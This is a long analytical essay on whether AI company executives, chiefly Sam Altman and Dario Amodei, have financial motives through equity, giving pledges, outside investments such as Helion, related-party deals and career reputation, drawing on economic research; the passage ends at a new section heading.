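An executive with a large stake in an AI company makes decisions that involve large sums, and those sums grow with the executive's fortune. An extra dollar surely means less to a billionaire than to a nurse, so whether the sums grow fast enough to keep motivating the executive depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises.

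Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. On this assumption each doubling of a fortune brings the same increase in satisfaction, whatever the fortune was to begin with. Forbes's September figures put Altman's wealth at one-eighth of Brockman's, or about $3.2 billion. Call it $3 billion. The 7 percent stake reported in September 2024 was worth $10.5 billion, and would have taken him to $13.5 billion. The increase in satisfaction would be:

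ln(13.5 billion) − ln(3 billion) = ln(4.5) ≈ 1.5

Someone who goes from $1 million to $4.5 million gets the same increase, because their wealth is also multiplied by 4.5. Each dollar is worth only a three-thousandth as much to the billionaire, who gains three thousand times as many. Few people would say that a person with $1 million has no financial interest in an offer of another $3.5 million.

Under the same assumption, a 1 percent rise in Anthropic's share price means about as much to Amodei as $10,000 would to someone with $1 million, because almost all of his wealth seems to be in the company. A 1 percent rise in OpenAI's share price adds perhaps 0.016 percent to Altman's fortune, which is like $160 to the same person. The $250 million of stock units that Anthropic granted Amodei in 2026 would be like a bonus of about $12,500 to that person.

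These comparisons assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of money, which may be wrong. In *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used surveys from more than 50 countries to estimate that a 1 percent rise in income cut the value of an extra dollar by about 1.26 percent, compared with the 1 percent a logarithm implies. The difference compounds between $1 million and $3 billion. With the steeper figure, Altman's move from $3 billion to $13.5 billion would add about an eighth as much satisfaction as the millionaire's move to $4.5 million. With a figure of 2, which some economists use when they study risk, it would add one three-thousandth as much, and Altman would be right that the money hardly mattered.

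Nobody knows which figure holds for billionaires. Layard and colleagues used data on ordinary incomes, so applying their estimate to a fortune of $3 billion is guesswork.

Research on income and happiness helps a little. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found in *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023) that for most Americans happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income well past $100,000 a year, levelling off only among the least happy fifth or so. But very few of the people in their data earned more than $500,000.

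Evidence on very large fortunes is scarcer and older. For *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (1985), Ed Diener, Jeff Horwitz and Robert Emmons wrote to 100 people on the Forbes list of the richest Americans, and 49 replied. They reported being happy 77 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for people who lived in the same areas. Unhappy people on the list may have been less likely to reply, and comparing the rich with their neighbours doesn't show whether more money makes people happier once they are already rich. Grant Donnelly and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires for *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predicts Their Happiness* (2018). Those with around $10 million were slightly happier than those with $1 million or $2 million. Michael Norton, one of the team, told The Atlantic that when he asked rich people how much they would need to be perfectly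 happy, nearly everyone named two or three times what they had.

Norton's finding is the most relevant to executives, because people can want more money even when it won't make them happier. Someone with $3 billion could be as happy as they will ever be and still work hard for a fourth billion. Large fortunes can pay for rocket companies, newspapers, political campaigns and charities, none of which has an obvious upper limit. Wealth is also a measure of who is ahead. Brockman being eight times richer than Altman made a headline, though the difference has no effect on how comfortably either man can live.

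Evidence from very rich people is mixed on whether they keep wanting more money. Musk was already the richest person in the world when SpaceX granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares in 2026. According to 张, the shares depend on targets for the company's market value, with one batch also linked to a settlement on Mars and another to data centres in space, and could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if he meets every target. Musk has said that he wants such shares for the votes. Even so, having $500 billion had plainly not made him indifferent to owning more. Plenty of other founders sell their companies, retire early and stay retired, but they attract less attention because they no longer run companies. The heads of AI firms kept going, so they are a poor sample for arguing that the rich always want more, and a worse one for arguing that they don't.

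Altman's reluctance to take equity in 2024 is some evidence that extra money mattered little to him. Anyone who valued money logarithmically would find it very hard to pass up the chance to become 4.5 times richer. But he may have thought that refusing would bring him something he valued more, such as a good reputation or more freedom to act.

No such test exists for Amodei, who has had shares from the start and never had to choose whether to accept them. He and his sister sold some in April 2026 at $25.91 each, before they listed at $83. The sale is consistent with wanting some cash and not trying to get the highest price for every share, but people also sell early because they worry that the price will fall.

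### The promise to give away 80 percent

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their Anthropic shares to philanthropic causes, which gives them an answer to concerns about their financial motives that Altman's defenders don't need. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined stake at about $99 billion and the pledge at nearly $80 billion, based on the price investors paid before the listing. At $85 a share, the stake is worth about $142 billion and the pledge about $114 billion, well above the roughly $77 billion the Gates Foundation held at the end of 2024.

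Anthropic says in its filing that the pledge is voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. A company selling shares to the public has to state such things plainly, so the wording doesn't suggest that the founders intend to back out. But under these terms, each founder still owns all of their shares and could keep them.

Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of the 245 million shares listed under Dario Amodei's name are already in two donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. The donor gives up ownership for good, usually takes the tax deduction at once, and later advises the charity on where to send the money. Amodei still votes the shares under proxy agreements. Dina reported that he can also vote shares that other people give to the two funds, so some of the 4.6 million may not have come from him. Even if they all did, they are less than 2 percent of the shares listed under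 his name.

In 2024 Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's wealth. More than 200 billionaires have signed it since 2010. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report from the left-wing Institute for Policy Studies, found that 32 of the original 57 American signers were still billionaires and that their combined wealth had more than doubled after inflation. Most have the rest of their lives to keep the promise, and a fortune in rising shares is hard to give away as fast as it grows. But because the pledge has no deadline, a signer can stay very rich for decades.

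If the founders honor their pledge in full, Amodei would keep 20 percent of a $20 billion stake, or $4 billion. A 1 percent rise in Anthropic's value would then bring him $40 million to keep, equal to 29 years of his present salary, and $160 million to give away.

In dollars, then, the pledge cuts his personal gain by four-fifths. In satisfaction it may not cut it at all. Whether Amodei ends up with all of his stake or a fifth of it, a 1 percent rise in the share price makes what he keeps 1 percent larger, and if satisfaction goes with the logarithm of wealth, those two increases feel the same:

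ln(0.2 × 1.01 × W) − ln(0.2 × W) = ln(1.01)

Here W is the value of his stake, and the 0.2 drops out. On Layard and colleagues' steeper curve, the pledge would strengthen the incentive by about half, because an extra dollar matters more to a man left with $4 billion than to a man with $20 billion. At this level of wealth, the incentive may be close to nothing with or without the pledge. But anyone who believes that $20 billion would tempt Amodei has little reason to change their mind because he has promised to keep only a fifth.

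A promise to give away everything above a fixed sum would work differently. If Amodei pledged to keep $1 billion and give away the rest, a rise in the share price would not increase what he kept, and only a catastrophic fall would reduce it. The founders chose a percentage instead, as most donors do.

That leaves the $160 million that would go to charity. Someone who cares about what their donations achieve has a reason to want more to give, and this reason may fade more slowly than the wish for personal comfort. A second house adds less to its owner's comfort than the first did, but if $5,000 protects enough children from malaria to save one life, the next $5,000 saves about one more, until the donor has paid for most of the good opportunities. A generous billionaire can therefore have a stronger motive to make money than a selfish one who already owns everything they want.

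Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and promised to give away nearly all of his fortune, argued in 2022 that people who earn money in order to donate it should accept much bigger gambles than people who earn it to spend. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. His case shows that someone who plans to give money away won't necessarily be careful in making it, though one case can't show that donors are reckless in general.

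There are two good replies on behalf of Anthropic's founders. First, their $114 billion is so large that the best opportunities for giving would begin to run out. The last billion would do much less good than the first, which weakens the case for big gambles. Second, a donor cares about the world in which the money gets spent. Someone who hopes to cure diseases with an Anthropic fortune gains nothing from a release that causes a catastrophe, even if the release first doubles the share price. A purely selfish shareholder would also lose from a catastrophe, but might accept serious harm to strangers if the company survived, whereas a sincere donor would count that harm against the release.

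Even if Amodei's pledge is sincere, his shares could still sway his judgment. If he believes the world will be better off with Anthropic ahead of its competitors and another $100 billion in the hands of thoughtful donors, then his conscience and his financial interest favor the same choices, and he has fewer chances to notice any such influence. The pledge also wouldn't reduce his authority, because the founders' majority of the votes comes from a special share that carries no claim on profits.

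## Money from outside investments

Altman owns nearly a third of Helion Energy, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and OpenAI has an agreement that may lead it to buy Helion's power. If OpenAI became a large customer, Altman could make billions of dollars without owning any OpenAI shares. The second premise of the no-equity argument about Altman, that someone who owns none of a company gains no money from its success, is therefore false in his case.

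A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and a person or firm with close ties to those who run it. Such deals are legal and may benefit the company, because executives often know a good supplier from having invested in it. But an executive can also profit from a deal that is bad for the company.

### What a bad deal is worth to the executive

Suppose an executive owns a fraction a of a supplier and a fraction b of the company they run, and the company pays the supplier T dollars more than its goods are worth. The executive gains a × T through the supplier and loses b × T through the company:

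net gain = (a − b) × T

An executive who owns 10 percent of the supplier and none of the company gains $100 million if the company overpays the supplier by $1 billion. If the executive also owned 7 percent of the company, the gain would fall to $30 million, and with 12 percent they would lose $20 million. Owning no shares in the company therefore makes overpaying more tempting. Jensen and Meckling worried about managers who buy supplies from friends, but here the manager owns part of the supplier.

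The formula also applies when the company undercharges a customer for its product or overpays to buy a start-up. In each case, T is the value the company gives away.

An executive who owns part of a supplier can also profit when the company pays that supplier a fair price. If the supplier earns $300 million on a contract at the market rate, an executive with a 10 percent stake is $30 million better off, and the company has lost nothing. The conflict of interest is then in choosing which supplier gets the work.

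A contract can also raise a supplier's value by far more than the money it brings in, because other customers and investors treat it as an endorsement. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to license posts from Reddit, the message-board site. Fortune (2024) reported that entities affiliated with Altman owned 8.7 percent of Reddit shortly before its stock market listing that March, more than twice the stake of its co-founder Steve Huffman. GeekWire put the deal at $200 million. Even if OpenAI had received nothing in return, those entities' share of the money would have been about $17 million. But Reddit's share price rose more than 10 percent on the news, which added $69 million to the value of Altman's holding, so checking only whether OpenAI had paid a fair price would have missed most of his gain.

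### The list shown in court

Altman has invested in so many companies that OpenAI could hardly avoid dealing with some of them. The Wall Street Journal's *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich*, from June 2024, valued the holdings he controlled at $2.8 billion or more. Altman estimated that he and his venture funds had invested in over 400 companies. The Journal described these holdings as "becoming a direct beneficiary of OpenAI's success". He had also borrowed from his bank, JPMorgan Chase, to invest in more private companies.

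In May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Molo, made a more precise list public when he showed the court a document giving the end-of-2025 value of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026), the largest were Helion, the payments company Stripe and Retro Biosciences, which works on extending human life. The others were Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then, the chip maker Cerebras, the device maker Humane, Software Applications, and two firms better known as Lattice and Formation Bio.

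The table applies the formula to the four companies for which a rough ownership share is available. It shows what Altman would gain if OpenAI overpaid each company by $100 million, first with no OpenAI shares and then with the 7 percent stake that the press reported in 2024. Each ownership share is estimated by dividing the value of his holding by the value of the whole company. The Reddit figure includes funds in which other people also have money.

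| Company | Dealings with OpenAI | Altman's stake | Gain with no OpenAI shares | Gain with 7 percent of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Agreements on future power, 2024 and 2026 | $1.65 billion, about 31 percent | $31 million | $24 million |
| Reddit | $200 million data deal, 2024 | Up to 8.7 percent, since sold | Up to $8.7 million | Up to $1.7 million |
| Stripe | Payment services | $633 million, 1 percent at most | $1 million at most | Loss of about $6 million |
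| Cerebras | Computing deal of $10 billion, later larger | $3.2 million, about 0.04 percent | $40,000 | Loss of about $7 million |

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras has attracted a good deal of suspicion because it is so big. The Information reported that OpenAI would spend more than $20 billion on Cerebras's chips and receive a stake in the company. *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, retold a June 2026 investigation by the Journal and emphasized that Altman's Cerebras shares had risen more than sixfold in half a year. That would make them worth about $20 million, or half a percent of his fortune. This is a lot of money, but it is such a small share of his wealth that Cerebras would be an odd choice if he wanted to enrich himself by steering contracts.

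Stripe is a similar case, because OpenAI would very likely have chosen it even without its connection to Altman. Quartz reported that Stripe was already worth $65 billion in 2024, and thousands of start-ups with no connection to Altman use it.

Helion accounts for about two-thirds of the value on the list, and Altman owns so much of it that shares in OpenAI would do little to offset his gain if OpenAI overpaid Helion. Even a 7 percent stake would remove less than a quarter of that gain. The investors who wanted Altman to have equity were right that it would give him a reason to guard OpenAI's money, but that reason would have been weakest in deals with Helion, where OpenAI most needed it.

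### Helion

Altman first invested in Helion in 2015, became its chairman, and put in $375 million of his own money in 2021. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement in 2024 and a second in March 2026, the month he left Helion's board. GeekWire reported that he described the first as giving OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later, and said he didn't know the details of the second. Helion has separately agreed to sell Microsoft electricity from its first plant, starting in 2028.

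OpenAI has not received any electricity from Helion, which has no revenue, and nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially. According to 新智元, Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, told the court that fusion was speculative and that she found the agreement baffling. Zilis has children with Musk, so she was not a neutral witness, but her description of fusion as speculative is not disputed.

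An opportunity to buy power that doesn't exist yet costs OpenAI very little. It may be worth much more to Helion, which can tell investors that one of the world's biggest users of electricity is waiting for its product.

Altman suggested that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times the previous one, according to Journal reporting quoted in a House Oversight Committee (2026) letter to him. That price would have raised the paper value of his stake from $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion.

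His gain at OpenAI's expense would have been much smaller. For $500 million, OpenAI would have received about 1.4 percent of Helion. In June 2026 other investors valued the company at $15.5 billion, as Mathur (2026), in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*, reported. At that price, OpenAI's shares would have been worth around $220 million, so it would have overpaid by $280 million. Altman's part of the overpayment would have come to about $85 million:

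0.306 × $280 million ≈ $85 million

Most of the $9 billion rise would have existed only on paper, since Altman could not have sold a third of Helion at the share price set by one small purchase. But a higher valuation lets a borrower ask for more credit, and he has pledged shares in start-ups as security for his credit line at JPMorgan.

Mathur's list of investors in the June round doesn't include OpenAI. 新智元 wrote that internal opposition had stopped Altman's proposal. According to the House letter, employees were "unnerved", and some stayed out of a chat channel about the deal because they feared their messages would end up in court. It is reassuring that OpenAI did not go through with the deal, but a company can't review a proposal well if its staff are afraid to write down what they think of it.

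Even without OpenAI's $500 million, the June round raised the value of Altman's stake in Helion to at least $4.1 billion, according to 新智元. That is a little less than his share at the end of 2025 would imply, perhaps because Helion has issued more shares to others. Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI, led the round. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI when it joined an earlier round at Altman's request, according to a person familiar with the discussions.

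Requests like that may be harder to police than contracts, because OpenAI pays nothing and its board may have nothing to approve. An investor who wants a place in OpenAI's next funding round has a reason to please its chief executive, who owns a third of Helion, a company that needs cash. Thrive and SoftBank may simply have thought Helion was a good investment. Stenlund (2026) reported in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* that the American government plans to put $175 million into Helion, and the government isn't doing so to get OpenAI shares.

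Altman would still have a financial interest in OpenAI's growth even if OpenAI and Helion never dealt with each other again, because Helion's value depends partly on how much electricity AI data centres are expected to need. This interest is the first place to look for the financial motive he is supposed to lack. A 1 percent rise in Helion's value now brings him about $41 million, roughly eighty times what he would gain from a 1 percent rise in OpenAI's value if he owned 1 percent of the Y Combinator fund.

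Money from outside investments is a motive to build more data centres, which is different from a motive to release a model before it is safe. Most of the conflicts on Molo's list concern whom OpenAI buys from, and an executive who favoured a weak supplier would waste money without making the product more dangerous. Helion is a partial exception, because AI would probably need fewer power stations if caution slowed its overall growth.

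### Longevity, rockets and failed chips

OpenAI was the supplier to Retro Biosciences, in which Altman invested $180 million. His stake was worth $258 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Retro built a model to redesign proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. Antonio Regalado described the model in *OpenAI has created an AI model for longevity science* (2025). OpenAI told him that Altman had not been directly involved and that the company never makes decisions based on his investments. OpenAI spent its engineers' time on the project but also got a striking demonstration of what its models could do in biology, and it's hard to tell which company benefited more.

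In the summer of 2025, Altman also approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker near Seattle, about working with OpenAI on data centres in orbit. He owned part of Stoke through his family office. Goel reports in *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?* that the talks stalled.

OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded to connect brains to computers. OpenAI was the largest investor in a funding round of about $250 million in January 2026. The investment came too late to be included in the list that Molo showed in court. The size of Altman's stake is not public.

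Altman's investments haven't always profited from their connection to OpenAI. In 2019, OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI, in which Altman had invested more than $1 million. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* that an attempt to sell the whole company fell through years later, and OpenAI ended up with some of its patents. Humane, another of his investments, sold most of its assets to the computer maker HP in 2025 for about half of what investors had put into it.

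### The fund in Altman's name

OpenAI announced a fund in 2021 to invest in young companies that build on its technology. Microsoft and other outside investors supplied the money. *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups* (Clark) counted at least 16 investments by the $100 million fund and described the access to OpenAI's technology that came with them.

Dan Primack revealed in *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) that Altman, not OpenAI, legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI replied that it had wanted to start quickly, that putting the fund in Altman's name was the easiest way, and that the arrangement was always temporary. It said he had not invested in the fund and had no financial interest in it. At the end of March 2024, about six weeks after Primack's article, OpenAI transferred control to Ian Hathaway, who already managed the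 fund's investments.

The person who controls a venture fund normally takes about a fifth of its profits. This fund raised a total of $175 million and held about $325 million of assets by the time Altman gave it up, so a fifth of the gain would have been roughly $30 million. If OpenAI's account is right, Altman made nothing from the fund, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the fund and had presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Keach Hagey, a Journal reporter who wrote a biography of Altman, gave a fuller account in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025). In the summer of 2023, a director overheard someone at a dinner party complaining that the fund's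 profits would not go to OpenAI's investors. The directors began asking questions and took months to establish that Altman owned the fund. Hagey wrote that executives first said he owned it for tax reasons, and later said it was for speed.

Toner described Altman as claiming to be independent. She presumably meant financially independent, which was the concern of OpenAI's rule about directors' stakes, since a chief executive is plainly not an outside director. In that sense Altman's claim may have been true, because a fund that pays him nothing is not a financial interest. But the directors were supposed to judge that for themselves, and they couldn't do so for an asset they had not heard of.

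### Disclosure, recusal and board review

OpenAI and Altman have both said much the same thing about these conflicts: he tells the board what he owns, he steps back when OpenAI deals with one of his companies, and directors without a stake approve the terms. Bret Taylor, the chairman, defended him along these lines in 2024. After Altman's return, the new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts and adopted a stricter policy, though it has not published the details.

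There is a serious case for allowing deals with insiders under safeguards. Delaware, where OpenAI's business is incorporated, protects such a deal if disinterested directors approve it in good faith, knowing the material facts. A complete ban would have prevented OpenAI from using Stripe or buying chips from Cerebras. OpenAI followed good practice when it bought Software Applications in October 2025. It announced that a fund associated with Altman had a passive holding in the company, named the two executives who had led the deal, and said that independent board committees had approved it.

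How well recusal works depends on what the executive steps back from. At the trial, Molo asked Altman what his recusal over Helion had covered, and he answered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." He had still brought Helion to the board's attention and recommended it. He also agreed that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and for years he did that while chairing an energy company.

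When he left Helion's board, he gave up his vote there but kept all his shares, so his financial incentive did not change. The same was true when he stepped down in 2025 as chairman of Oklo, a nuclear fission company, to allow for possible deals with OpenAI.

When OpenAI and Reddit announced their deal, they disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. A reader would have assumed that Altman stayed out of it. Two years later, he testified that he had taken part in the negotiations because the board asked him to, as the person who knew most about the matter. He said that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action and that other people were in the room. He called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal." Recusal would normally rule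 out negotiating, but the board did know about his stake and kept the final decision.

When Altman steps back, the obvious person to take his place is Brockman, the president. Brockman has also invested in Helion. According to the House letter, he has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and owns a percentage of Altman's family fund. He also has nearly $30 billion of OpenAI shares, so he would lose far more than he gained if OpenAI overpaid a supplier. Those shares give him the incentive that Altman lacks, but they don't make him disinterested in the ordinary sense.

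Board review is the strongest of the safeguards, provided the directors know what the chief executive owns. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 felt they knew too little about his investments to tell how OpenAI's deals might benefit him. A board that meets a few times a year cannot easily track investments in more than 400 companies unless he gives it a complete list and keeps it up to date. Only OpenAI's directors can say whether he now does so.

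### What happens at other companies

Economists call it "tunnelling" when the people who control a company divert its value to themselves. The term originally referred to Czech insiders emptying newly privatised firms in the 1990s, and Simon Johnson, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer brought it into finance in *Tunneling* (2000). Some insiders simply steal, but others use what looks like ordinary business, such as sales at prices that favour them, loan guarantees, or taking an opportunity that belonged to the company.

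Johnson and colleagues used several cases to show that tunnelling can be legal, even in rich countries. One concerned a French company, SARL Peronnet. The family that controlled it set up a second company, which it owned outright, to build a warehouse and rent it to SARL Peronnet. The minority shareholders sued. The court sided with the family because SARL Peronnet needed a warehouse and the shareholders could not prove that the family had acted only for its own benefit.

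OpenAI needs electricity, chips and data, so almost any deal with one of Altman's companies would pass the test the French court used. American courts are stricter and may ask whether the terms were fair, unless disinterested directors have approved them. In practice, protection against unfair terms therefore depends almost entirely on those directors.

The families in such studies usually own a good part of the company they drain, and the formula predicts that they will drain the one in which they own least. Marianne Bertrand, Paras Mehta and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this on Indian business groups in *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002). They estimated how much each firm's profit should rise when its industry did well, then looked at where the money went. Some of it was missing from firms in which the controlling family owned little and appeared in firms in which it owned a lot. Jordan Siegel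 and Prithwiraj Choudhury re-examined the evidence in 2012 and argued that differences in the firms' business strategies could explain the pattern, which makes the result less certain than it once seemed.

Evidence from American companies is closer to OpenAI's situation. In *Valuation of Firms that Disclose Related Party Transactions* (2010), Mark Kohlbeck and Brian Mayhew used data from before the 2002 accounting reforms to compare large listed firms that disclosed related-party transactions with firms that disclosed none. Investors valued the firms that disclosed transactions less highly, and those firms' later returns were slightly lower. The discount came mainly from simple arrangements with directors, officers and large shareholders, such as loans and consulting fees.

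Kohlbeck and Mayhew could not show that the deals caused the low valuations. Badly run companies may do more business with insiders and also be worth less for other reasons. Michael Ryngaert and Shawn Thomas got a little further in *Not All Related Party Transactions (RPTs) Are the Same* (2012) by separating deals that began before the other party became an insider from those that began afterward. They found that the earlier deals, such as those with a firm whose owner later joined the company's board, were harmless on average. When a company started dealing with someone who was already an insider, its value and profits tended to be lower.

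Altman owned shares in Helion, Reddit and Cerebras before OpenAI signed contracts with them, which puts all three deals in the group that Ryngaert and Thomas found more worrying. Their finding is an average from older, listed companies, so it can't show that any of the three was a bad deal. It does suggest that outsiders are right to want to see the terms, and that an assurance that everyone followed the policy is not a good substitute.

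### The inquiries

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. He said the committee was investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of start-ups in which they hold stakes. He asked for a briefing on the audit committee's work and for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, by 22 May. The House committee has announced no findings since.

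Four days after Comer's letter, while Altman was on the witness stand, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to examine OpenAI's listing documents especially closely. Austin Knudsen of Montana led the group. The group claimed that Altman has "a history of self-dealing" and said it was writing partly to protect state pension funds, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* quotes a press release in which Knudsen said he had "serious concerns about OpenAI's leadership".

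The SEC has not confirmed any inquiry into Altman's holdings and declined to comment to Reuters. The summary of 新智元's article refers to an SEC investigation, but the article itself describes only a request for one from the attorneys general.

The trial also ended without a ruling on whether the deals had been fair to OpenAI. WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic* reported that the judge and jury dismissed Musk's claims because he had filed them too late.

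A stock market listing would probably reveal more than any of these inquiries. A company that lists in America must describe every deal above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, and explain how it approves such deals. OpenAI's draft filing is still confidential. According to 新智元's account of a leak to The Information, 45 percent of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties. That category includes big investors such as Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing power, so the figure shows almost nothing about Altman's own companies.

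*OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a listing "may be a while" because some things are easier for a private company. A delay could affect what the public learns, because a newly listed company's disclosures generally have to go back three financial years. If OpenAI publishes its IPO paperwork in 2027, it should cover the Reddit deal of May 2024. If OpenAI waits until 2028, it may be able to leave that deal out, though it would probably still have to describe any agreement with Helion that remained in force.

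## Reputation as future income

A chief executive with a flat salary, no shares and no outside investments can still make money from a company's success, because success brings better offers later. Economists use the term "career concerns" for this incentive to perform well now for the sake of later pay, offers and standing. This is another reason to reject the second premise, that someone who owns none of a company gains no money from its success. An executive can't sell or sign away a reputation, as they could a stake in a supplier or a future grant of shares.

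### How a flat salary can still reward results

Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that companies may not need to tie managers' pay to results, because managers already worry about what other employers will think of them. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, turned this idea into a model. A manager's output in year t is:

output = talent + effort + luck

Nobody, including the manager, knows how talented the manager is. Employers see only the manager's total output. They pay each year's wage in advance, and competition between them raises it to match the output they expect.

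Working harder this year therefore doesn't raise this year's wage. But it raises output, and because employers attribute some of the increase to talent, they offer higher wages in every later year.

How much more depends on what they already know. Suppose that a career lasts 20 years, and that one year's results are as informative as everything employers knew at the start. If the manager produces an extra $1 million in the first year, the second year's wage rises by half of that, the third year's by a third, and so on:

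$1 million × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ $2.6 million

The same extra output in year 10 brings only about $670,000 in later wages, because employers by then have nine other years of results to judge by. In year 19 it brings $50,000, and in the last year it brings nothing. Someone who owned all the output would gain $1 million from it in any year, so in this example the new manager has a stronger incentive than an owner, and the veteran has a weaker one.

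Employers know that new managers work hard and allow for it when they judge talent, so the hard work doesn't fool them. But a manager who worked less would look less able than they really were, so everyone has to work hard. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race.

The incentive lasts longer if talent changes over time, because employers then never finish learning about it. In that version of the model, the manager's gain from each extra dollar of output settles at:

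β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)

Here β is what a dollar next year is worth today, and μ is the weight that employers keep on their old opinion when they see a new result. If β is 0.9 and μ is 0.5, the manager gains about 82 cents. If the manager doesn't mind waiting for the money, β is 1 and the gain is a full dollar, the case in which Fama was right. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

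Real chief executives collect far less than the full value they add, so the pattern over time is more useful than the amounts. It suggests that Altman, who is 41, could have decades to profit from his reputation. His job has also changed a great deal. OpenAI was a research laboratory when he took over, then became a maker of consumer software, and now signs computing contracts worth many billions of dollars. Success at running a research laboratory is weak evidence of ability to manage contracts of that size, so even a very famous executive still has to show he can do the new job.

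### Pay near the end of a career

If reputation motivates people less as they approach retirement, their pay should depend more on results. Gibbons and Murphy (1991) derived this prediction in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* and tested it on American chief executives who left their companies between 1974 and 1989. For those with many years left in the job, a 10 percent rise in the company's stock market value was associated with a pay rise of about 1 percent. For those with few years left, the associated pay rise was about 1.8 percent.

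This is what the theory predicts, but it shows how boards behave, not whether reputation makes managers work harder. There is also another explanation. Barron and Chulkov (2022), in *Incentive Pay Prior to CEO Turnover When Effort Choices Have Lasting Effects*, studied more than 3,000 American companies and found that bonuses followed profits more closely when a chief executive was about to leave as planned or had reached retirement age, but not before unplanned departures. In their account, a manager's work this year also improves next year's results, but a manager who is leaving won't be there to collect next year's bonus. The board therefore has to pay more for this year's results, even if the manager cares nothing for reputation.

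A chief executive with a long career ahead has more to gain from the company's success than one who is about to retire. A company that wanted its chief executive to have no financial interest in its success would do better to hire a 68-year-old who had firmly decided to retire after the job than to withhold shares from a 41-year-old.

### Board seats and awards

Even retired executives can profit from a good record. *What Happens to CEOs After They Retire* (Brickley, Coles and Linck, 1998) followed 277 retired chief executives to see who sat on company boards two years after leaving. Those who had performed well were more likely to remain on their own company's board and to join the boards of others. According to a press release from Newswise, those who stayed on their own board had produced annual stock returns 10.7 percent higher in their final years as chief executive than those who did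 not, and accounting returns 1.9 percent higher.

*What's happened over the past 10 years to the selection of retired CEOs* compares chief executives who retired in 1989–1993 with those who retired in 1998–2002. Accounting performance helped explain who got seats on other companies' boards in the earlier group but not in the later one. Stock performance came to matter more for whether retired chief executives stayed on their own company's board. A 25 percent change in stock performance raised the chance of staying by 11 percent in the earlier group and 51 percent in the later one.

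These studies show that a good record brings rewards, but not that executives work in order to get those rewards. The rewards are also small by the standards of AI companies. A seat on a large American company's board pays roughly $300,000 a year, which would matter to many retired managers but hardly to a billionaire.

Awards offer a better test of what status itself is worth, because a magazine can change an executive's status overnight without changing the company. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) compared winners of prestigious business awards with similar chief executives who had not won. The winners' pay rose afterwards, in dollars and relative to other top executives. They also joined more outside boards and wrote more books. But over three years, their shareholders' returns fell 15 to 26 percent behind those of the comparison group.

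Magazines tend to give prizes after unusually good years, and ordinary years usually follow, so some decline was likely anyway. Comparing winners with people who had similar records deals with much of this problem, but not with qualities that editors noticed and researchers couldn't measure. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse*, Malmendier and Tate concede that charisma might attract both journalists and outside offers, and might also be associated with more volatile results.

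Even so, the winners earned more while their companies did worse, which suggests that reputation can raise income regardless of results. Time magazine named Altman its CEO of the Year in December 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI's directors dismissed him. For someone on a token salary, such a prize probably helps more in dealing with investors than in negotiating pay.

### Money raised by people who left OpenAI

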